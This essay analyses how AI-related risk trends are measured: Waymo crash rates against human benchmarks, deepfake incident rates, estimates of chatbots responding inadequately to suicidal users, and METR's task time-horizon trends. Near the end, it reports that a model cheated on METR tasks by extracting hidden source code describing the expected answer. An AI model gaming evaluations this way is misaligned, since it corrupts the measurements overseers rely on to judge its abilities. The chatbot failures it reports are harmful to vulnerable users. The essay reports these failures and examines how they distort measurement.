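A crash rate means little without a benchmark, the rate at which human drivers would crash on the same miles. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) derives such rates from police reports for the areas where driverless services run. Scanlon, Kusano and the other researchers who developed these benchmarks work for Waymo.

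Waymo's figures to June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require. The human rates in the table are for the streets where Waymo drives, and the last column shows how each city compares using the average human rate for all five cities instead of the city's own.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction, local benchmark | Reduction, pooled benchmark |
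|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 85% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 82% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 86% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 79% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's advantage looks larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco with the pooled benchmark, but far larger in San Francisco with the local benchmarks. Waymo's crash rate varies between cities by a factor of less than two, while the human rate varies by a factor of more than three, so the differences in the percentages come mostly from the human drivers.

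The choice matters even more for fatal crashes. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's, so a robotaxi as safe as the local drivers would look about three times as safe as the average human driver in Boston and three times as dangerous in Memphis.

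Rates also differ within a city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, calculate the human crash rate in each, and weight it by the miles that Waymo drives there:

benchmark = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / total Waymo miles

The adjusted benchmark is the crash rate human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo does. In San Francisco, the adjustment raises the benchmark for police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles, because Waymo drives more in busy areas with many crashes. It raises the benchmark by 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would be 21% above the national human rate of 3.3, but 50% below the adjusted San Francisco rate.

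These adjustments change as the service area changes. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, so the adjusted benchmark was below the city average. By June 2024 the fleet had moved into the north-east and the benchmark was 38% above the average. If Waymo had been equally safe relative to human drivers throughout, its crash rate would have risen by more than a third. A forecaster who saw only the crash rate might have blamed the software for the rise. Something similar happened near Phoenix, where the benchmark needed almost no adjustment for Waymo's older vehicles, which stayed in suburban Chandler, but its newer ones also drive downtown.

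Crash rates also vary by hour. Chen and colleagues found that 40.5% of Waymo's miles in San Francisco fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% of human miles. Adjusting for hour alone raised the human benchmark for police-reported crashes by 7%. They lacked the data to adjust for place and hour together, and their hourly traffic figures were from 2016. Newer data in *Not All Miles are Equal* show that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average. Only 1.5% of human miles fall in those hours, so they barely affect the all-day average. The table above adjusts for place but not for hour, so it probably understates Waymo's advantage somewhat.

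### What a new city does to the total

The pooled human benchmark of 3.77 is the average of the city benchmarks weighted by Waymo's miles, so it changes when the share of miles driven in each city changes. At the end of 2025, Waymo's figures covered 170.7 million miles, 40% of them in Phoenix. Six months later, Phoenix's share had fallen to 34%, Los Angeles's had risen from 22% to 25%, and Atlanta, newly included, accounted for 3%.

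Applying the June 2026 city rates to both dates isolates the effect of this shift. The human benchmark then rises from 3.64 to 3.77 and Waymo's rate from 0.66 to 0.67, while the reduction stays at 82%. The benchmark for the 100.6 million miles added to the comparison is 10% higher than for the earlier miles, but the added miles are only 37% of the total, so the cumulative average rises by much less.

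A larger expansion could raise Waymo's pooled crash rate even if its cars became no less safe. If Waymo added 100 million miles in a city with Atlanta's rates, its pooled crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.71, and its advantage over human drivers would also rise, from 82% to 84%. Adding the same number of miles in a city with Los Angeles's rates would raise the crash rate to 0.72 and cut the advantage to 79%.

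The pooled total can also leave out the newest cities. In September 2025 Waymo (2025) excluded Atlanta and Mountain View from its pooled comparison because it had driven too few miles there. The two cities together had only two reported crashes, neither with injuries, so excluding them did not make the result look better. But a pooled rate that includes cities only after they have enough miles cannot be used to detect problems in the first months of a launch.

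Cumulative totals also respond slowly to change. If Waymo's injury crash rate had risen by 50% over the latest 100 million miles, the cumulative rate would have risen by less than a fifth. Waymo pools all its software and hardware versions because smaller samples give less certain results. This is reasonable for judging the programme as a whole, but a forecaster estimating next year's crash rate needs separate figures for the latest period.

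Someone forecasting crashes in a new city must also decide whether to use Waymo's pooled crash rate or its pooled percentage advantage. For Los Angeles, the 82% advantage predicts 0.44 injury crashes per million miles and the pooled rate predicts 0.67, while the actual rate is 0.86. For Atlanta, the advantage predicts 1.15 and the pooled rate 0.67, while the actual rate is 0.81. The pooled rate is closer to the actual rate in every city except Austin. But there are only five cities, and none of them has much snow, so neither number is a safe starting point for forecasting crashes in a northern winter.

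Waymo's reduction in crashes relative to human drivers varies even more by crash type than by city. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) divides crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the figures to June 2026, Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries where humans would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Further improvement at intersections can barely lower the total, so a forecaster who extends Waymo's past gains should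 look mainly at whether front-to-rear crashes are falling.

### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. According to CBT News, the study covers 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

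The two analyses agree much less on individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. San Francisco therefore has one of the weakest results in the IIHS analysis but the strongest in Waymo's injury figures. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco, and Chen and colleagues describe a likely mechanism. California's state database must include crashes with injuries, but some police forces report only some of their damage-only crashes, or none. This makes human drivers look safer than they are and reduces Waymo's apparent advantage. The Austin result is based on a small sample from the service's early period, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower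 crash rates* (2026) notes that the researchers gave the same caution.

IIHS also had to judge which of Waymo's crashes were comparable, because robotaxi companies must report even slight contact. It classed only 22% of 736 reported crashes as likely to have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. If the true share were 30%, the 68% reduction would shrink to about 56%, other things being equal.

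Waymo raises human drivers' injury crash rate by 47% because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, and its reduction in Los Angeles would be 49% instead of 65%. Some correction is clearly right, but Waymo applies a national estimate to every city and acknowledges that reporting may vary by location. Human drivers' injury crash rate is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but their rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is only 1.5 times as high. San Francisco having more pedestrians and cyclists could explain part of this gap, and so could differences in how police record minor injuries.

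Rates of the most severe crashes are uncertain because such crashes are rare. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for one.

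Insurance claims provide a way to check crash rates without relying on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population, according to a review of the evidence in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re produced that comparison with Waymo, so it is not independent. Streetsblog USA makes another criticism, calling the average human driver far too low a bar. The comparison partly addresses this, because the reductions against newer cars with modern safety features were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

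IIHS's main complaint is about the data, and it says the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* converts federal crash reports into rates using mileage totals that Waymo itself announces. Waymo publishes its miles by city voluntarily, so outsiders depend on the company for the mileage they need to track its crash rate.

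## Deepfakes and chatbot self-harm: two harms with no direct count of use

Forecasters can calculate a crash rate for self-driving cars by dividing crashes by miles driven, but no public record shows how many deepfakes people make or how many people tell a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. To calculate a rate for these harms, a forecaster must first estimate those numbers from other data, and any error in the estimates carries over into the rate.

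### Exposure from GitHub stars

A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that imitates a real person. Abraham and colleagues analyse 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between March 2017 and September 2025. They estimate exposure using stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can star a project much as they would bookmark it. They add up the stars of eight projects that swap faces or clone voices, and halve the value of each star every 24 months because tools go out of date.

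This index enters a negative binomial regression as an offset, a term with a fixed coefficient of 1:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + c × search interest + log(exposure)

Subtracting log(exposure) from both sides leaves the logarithm of incidents per unit of exposure on the left, so the other terms describe the rate. The fixed coefficient means that if exposure doubles and nothing else changes, the model predicts twice as many incidents. This is a reasonable assumption for miles driven but a strong one for stars, because people may star a face-swapping program without ever running it, and those who do run it may make anywhere from one video to ten thousand.

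The half-life reduces the value of a project's old stars whether or not people still use the software. Roop, one of the eight projects, is an example. According to GitHub's *Roop* page, its developer abandoned it after a collaborator added a "problematic video" to the documentation in 2023, but the software still works. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / s0md3v / roop*, an entry in a public catalogue of software projects, lists 30,054 stars about a year after the last change to the code. It also lists 6,814 forks, copies that other people can develop and use without starring the original.

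The group also rescales the index to run from 10 to 100. Multiplying an offset by a constant would change only the intercept, but compressing its range changes the estimated rate. If the discounted number of stars grew a hundredfold while the index grew tenfold, the remaining factor of ten would appear as a rise in incidents per unit of exposure.

To adjust for media attention, the model includes a monthly index of worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". A rise of one standard deviation in searches is associated with 88% more incidents, holding exposure and time constant. This estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.121), with a 95% interval from about 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many. The adjustment is useful when press interest leads editors to find more cases, but it may also remove some of the real harm, because incidents such as the Taylor Swift deepfake of January 2024 also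 make people search for the word.

### A break before its supposed cause

Abraham and colleagues then look for breaks in the incidents that the regression does not explain:

excess risk = log(actual incidents) − log(expected incidents)

Changepoint detection finds breaks in July 2020 and March 2022. Excess risk averages 0.43 standard deviations above its mean over the 43 months remaining after the second break. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, so the group concludes that the change appeared in the adjusted series about a year earlier. The group links the break to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, another face-swapping program.

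But neither program was on GitHub in March 2022. Ecosyste.ms lists Roop's repository as created on 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's on 17 August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the break. A developer can share a program before putting it on GitHub, but the group's own list of tools describes Roop as the trigger of a viral explosion in 2023.

If the March 2022 date is right, something else caused the break. If the two programs did cause the rise, it began in 2023 and the adjusted series gave no early warning. A less strict setting of the changepoint algorithm supports the later date:

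| Penalty for each break | Period | Incidents per month | Average excess risk (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 3.0 | July 2020 – February 2022 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
| 3.0 | March 2022 – September 2025 | 6.5 | +0.43 |
| 1.0 | March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| 1.0 | October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
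| 1.0 | January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| 1.0 | February 2025 – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

With the lower penalty, the period that includes most of 2022 has the same average excess risk as 2017 to mid-2020. The high-risk period starts in January 2023, when the raw counts also surge. That start is still more than four months before Roop appeared, so Roop could explain only a later part of the rise. As with self-driving cars, all the break dates fall on multiples of five months, so each is approximate.

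Another problem is that incidents occurred only once every three to five months before 2022, so most months have a count of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The calculation must adjust for this, but the published formula doesn't show how. In a month without incidents, excess risk depends only on the expected count and falls when that count rises. This probably explains why excess risk dropped in July 2020 even though incidents became slightly more frequent. Most of the jump in March 2022 is a recovery from this dip, since average excess risk after the jump is only about half a standard deviation above its average from 2017 to mid-2020.

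The same weakness affects the group's tests of policies. They find that excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020, and call this strong mitigation. The test compares the three months before the update with the three months after, when the database recorded about one incident every three or four months. One more or one fewer incident could produce much of that difference.

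### What the sensitivity checks support

Abraham and colleagues repeat the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, and with four values of the negative binomial model's dispersion parameter. They find a change from low to high risk with each half-life and dispersion value. Penalties from 3.0 to 7.5 all give three segments, and any threshold between −0.05 and +0.43 for separating low from high risk classifies the segments the same way.

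These checks support a lasting rise sometime between 2021 and 2023, but not an exact date. In the reruns, the main break falls in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and in September 2021 with the 24-month half-life used in the main analysis. The penalty of 3.0 is also the lowest tested value that gives three segments, and values from 1.0 to 2.5 give five.

The choice of dispersion parameter is also questionable. The group chose 1.5 (log-likelihood −163.5), but 0.5 fits the data much better (−151.2). They rejected values below 1 because these left too little variation for changepoint detection. Choosing a worse fit to keep breaks detectable makes the breaks less convincing, although the group reports the same change from low to high risk with 0.5.

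Incidents per unit of exposure can keep growing while excess risk stays flat, as it did after March 2022, because the regression already includes a time trend and excess risk measures only deviations from it. If the regression measures time in years, as the size of its coefficients suggests, the fitted trend in incidents per unit of exposure rises about fivefold between March 2022 and September 2025, with search interest held constant. The trend coefficients are uncertain, but a forecaster who took flat excess risk to mean a constant incident rate would leave out this growth.

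The group's forecasts of monthly incidents over the following twelve months vary widely by model. An ARIMA model predicts 8.8 a month, with a 95% interval of 5 to 12. Prophet, a forecasting program that extends the recent trend, predicts 16.4, with an interval of 12 to 21. A Gaussian process, which here drifts back towards its long-run average, predicts 2.6, with an interval of 0 to 6, which doesn't overlap with Prophet's. The average of the three forecasts, 9.3, would be a drop of almost a third from the 13.2 a month recorded between February and September 2025. The average is lower because the ARIMA model and the Gaussian process assume that incidents will return towards an earlier level. The group regards the spread as a reason to plan for several scenarios.

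### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) decline to estimate a rate for deepfake investment scams in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose about 1.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, but only some of the complaints involved deepfakes. Exposure would be the number of scam attempts, including failed ones, and nobody records that number.

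More data is available for chatbots than for deepfakes, because OpenAI has published figures on conversations about suicide. The question is how many conversations with US users about suicidal thoughts or self-harm include a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. Incident databases record almost none of these cases. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Only six of the 12 were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests or articles that combined many cases.

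The estimate of US chatbot users starts with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide. There were 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% are in the United States, which gives 25 million for January 2024. ChatGPT then had roughly three quarters of web traffic to the main chatbots, so dividing by 0.75 gives about 34 million US users of all chatbots. The same calculation for December 2025, with a smaller ChatGPT share, gives about 243 million.

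OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply this percentage to every chatbot and every week. At one conversation per user, this gives about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 at the end of 2025. The totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

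The last input is the share of inadequate responses. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, the group estimates 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying gives about 2.4 million inadequate responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Drawing straight lines between the known user numbers closely reproduces these totals and also shows how 2025 divides up:

| Period | Conversations (millions) | Inadequate share | Inadequate responses (millions) |
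|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |

Conversations tripled while inadequate responses rose by a factor of about 1.7. The rate per conversation therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, or to 0.55 of its former value. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7.)

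On these inputs, inadequate responses peaked at about 640,000 a month in July 2025 and fell to about 125,000 in December, slightly below the level of January 2024. The yearly totals do not show this decline. Extending the yearly growth would give almost 7 million inadequate responses in 2026, but if the number of conversations and the inadequate share both stayed at their December levels, the total would be about 1.5 million. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

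### Assumptions from one company

A constant error in OpenAI's 0.15% figure would not affect the trends. But the figure is from late 2025, and people may have become more willing to confide in chatbots since January 2024. In that case, the estimate counts too many conversations in 2024 and so understates the growth in exposure.

The level of harm is even less certain, because OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations. If chatbots respond better in ordinary conversations about suicide, the 60% rate and the totals in millions are too high. The fall in the rate could still be right if the models improved by the same proportion in both kinds of conversation. The group also had no figures for models before GPT-4o and applied one percentage to the first 19 months. Users can choose older models, and responses can get worse over long conversations, which adds to the uncertainty.

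The riskiest assumption is probably that OpenAI's competitors improved as much as it did. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. If other chatbots accounted for 37% of conversations in the last five months of 2025 and 60% of their responses were still inadequate, the 2025 total would be about 5.3 million instead of 4 million. The rate per conversation would still fall, but only to about 0.72 of its 2024 value instead of 0.55.

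### Four labels for two trends

Mengesha and colleagues turn the results into a label that depends on whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

Chatbot self-harm is classed as "mitigating", even though the estimated number of inadequate responses rose by two thirds. The group warns that the label does not describe the total amount of harm. A regulator can use the label to judge whether responses are improving, but a crisis service needs the total to plan its staffing.

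The group also calculates how firmly the data support each label. It gives each estimate a 95% range, from the estimate divided by an uncertainty factor u to the estimate multiplied by u. It sets u at 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, which puts conversations in 2025 between 8 and 18 million. It then draws many random values from these ranges and labels each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat.

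With the rounded totals, harm per conversation falls in just over 82% of draws and rises in just under 14%, while exposure rises in nearly all of them. The published weights are lower because the group subtracts the smaller percentage from the larger, which leaves about 69%, and divides this between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to their draws. It labels the rest "unclassifiable". The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. A forecaster who reads 58.6% as the probability that the rate fell will be less confident of a fall than the group's assumptions imply.

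The random draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the group calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the inadequate share. If the conversation count is too high, both figures are too high and the rate is unaffected. The probability that the rate fell is about 82% with independent errors. It is about 91% when the calculation allows for this shared error and keeps the same uncertainty factors.

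All these percentages depend on uncertainty factors that the group describes as rough estimates. The same method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91% for self-driving crashes, although the crash rate fell by almost the same proportion, to 0.58 of its 2024 value. The weight is higher mainly because the group used an uncertainty factor of 1.1 for crashes, which companies must report to federal authorities.

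### Teenagers and companion platforms

Most of the prominent suicide cases blamed on chatbots involve teenagers. Many teenagers use companion platforms such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas. Mengesha and colleagues note that these platforms tend to validate users' thinking instead of challenging it. The estimate nevertheless applies the same percentages to a 15-year-old on a companion platform as to an adult using ChatGPT.

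If the rate worsened in a small group, the average would barely change. Suppose companion platforms host 5% of the conversations in both years, and their share of inadequate responses rises from 60% to 80% while other chatbots improve as estimated. Inadequate responses on companion platforms would quadruple, from 120,000 to 480,000. The overall rate would still fall from 60% to about 36%, instead of 33%, and the label would remain "mitigating".

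If companion platforms respond worse than general chatbots, part of the fall in the overall rate could also come from a shift in use toward general chatbots. Character.AI's monthly users rose about 60%, from 28 million in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, while the estimated number of conversations across all chatbots tripled.

The group recommends separate analyses of teenagers and companion platforms. The figures it cites for them, from 2024 and 2025, measure use rather than harm. In a survey from April and May 2025, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support. These numbers could help estimate exposure, but calculating a rate also requires knowing the share of inadequate responses on those platforms, which OpenAI's tests of its own models don't measure.

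## Length of task AI can complete: one trend or several

Forecasts of AI capabilities raise the same problem as counts of incidents, because a single trend line may combine skills that improve at different speeds. The best-known trend line comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

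### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

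probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how strongly success depends on length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%. On METR's original tasks, β averages about 0.6, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

METR's January 2026 table gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. With a β of 0.6, GPT-5 would succeed on 65% of tasks half that long and 86% of tasks an eighth that long. It would succeed on 80% of tasks about 43 minutes long, a fifth of that horizon.

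The curve averages over very different tasks. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A three-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a three-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for three hours.

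To find a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons:

log₂ h = a + release date / doubling time

### Three windows and three forecasts

The doubling time depends heavily on the first year included. METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and published doubling times for both versions. In the table below, the last two columns use the revised tasks, and the forecasts start from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025.

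| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 6.8 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 9.4 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 14.8 hours |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, which lies between the two faster forecasts and implies a doubling time of 104 days since GPT-5. Cotra, who works at METR, had expected the long-run trend to produce a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

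This result only weakly favours the shorter windows, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains all three forecasts. The forecasts also depend on the starting point. Claude Opus 4.5, released about two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Starting from there, the three rates give forecasts of about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours, all below 12.

The figures are also not strictly comparable. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. GPT-5's estimate of 214 minutes predates the correction, and Cotra gave the 12-hour figure two days after it. A 10% error in GPT-5's horizon would shift each forecast by 10%.

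The choice of window matters far more in longer forecasts. After six months, the highest forecast is about twice the lowest. After a year, the three forecasts are 13, 25 and 62 hours, and after two years the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The window since 2024 reacts most quickly to a change in the trend, but it contains the fewest models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

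An estimate from a recent window can also change within months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. By January 2026, after several more releases, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year.

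### A change of yardstick

When METR revised its tasks, it added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the definitions or human completion times of 53 others. Many of the changes fixed tasks that had confusing instructions, contained scoring errors or were easy to exploit.

| Model | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
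| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The same models showed faster growth on the revised tasks. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 877 days apart, the horizon grew 26-fold on the original tasks and 61-fold on the revised ones, which correspond to doubling times of 188 and 148 days. For all leading models since 2023, the revision shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but the doubling time fell by about 20%, while the growth rate rose by about 26%.

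METR moved its tests to different software at the same time, but the switch seems to have had little effect. On the revised tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the revised suite measures a slightly different trend.

The OECD's switch to language models created a similar problem for incident counts, but METR tested 14 models on the revised tasks, so forecasters can estimate how much of the apparent acceleration comes from the revision. On the original tasks, the horizon doubled 1.9 times a year over the whole period and 3.4 times a year since the start of 2024. On the revised tasks, it doubled 4.1 times a year since the start of 2024. About two thirds of the rise from 1.9 to 4.1 therefore appears on the original tasks. The remaining third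 comes from the revision, including differences in which models METR tested.

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the revised trend combines old estimates for these models with new ones for later models. The long-run trend could therefore still be sensitive to such revisions, even though the full-period figure stayed at 196 days.

### Why long horizons are unreliable

In May 2026, when METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its revised tasks. To locate a 50% horizon precisely, METR needs plenty of tasks on which a model sometimes fails, and it has few such tasks for the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those.

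If all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours and β were 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 20 of them and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 24. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of three or four tasks. Running each task more times helps little if a model always succeeds on some and always fails on others. The width of the intervals reflects this problem. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimated horizon for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times for Opus 4.6.

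Cheating is another source of error. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found the estimated horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. It also thinks the prompts used in a test can affect how often a model cheats. If newer models cheat more often, a trend in horizons partly reflects METR's rules for handling cheating, much as a trend in incident reports partly reflects how likely incidents are to be reported.

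METR has since moved towards harder and more varied tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a constrained competition to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of conceptual argument. On 20 November, it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially.

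### The case for an S-shaped curve

An exponential trend is hard to distinguish from the early part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a sigmoid at least as well:

h = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k × (release date − inflection date)))

Ge and colleagues fit a sigmoid to the results of 15 leading models on the original tasks, with the newest model dating from November 2025. They date the curve's inflection to 6 June 2025, when it stops getting steeper and reaches half its ceiling. METR had rejected a sigmoid because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

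The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In squared minutes, overestimating a four-minute horizon by a factor of two adds only 16 to the total, while missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on forecasting models outside the data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

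Later models provide a better test. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. The sigmoid passes close to both, so its value in June must be about 105 minutes and its ceiling about three and a half hours. Opus 4.5 exceeded that ceiling on the same tasks, with a horizon of 289 minutes, but its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes is too wide for the result to be conclusive.

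The result for Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the simple sigmoid. If the revised tasks raise the sigmoid's ceiling by 55%, as they raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling becomes about 5.4 hours, which is less than half of the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 and barely above the lower end of that estimate's interval. A forecaster who relied on the simple sigmoid would probably have been badly wrong within months.

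Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two parts, which is harder to test. It treats the horizon as the product of a base capability, which comes from more data and larger models, and a boost from reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. The overall trend can look steady if growth in one makes up for the flattening of the other. Once both have flattened, only a new breakthrough can sustain the growth.

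Ge and colleagues prove that a simpler version, a product of evenly spaced sigmoids, grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. That version cannot explain an acceleration, because a sigmoid's percentage growth rate falls continuously and the growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. The fitted model can accelerate only because its reasoning term is added to 1, and so contributes little until it becomes large.

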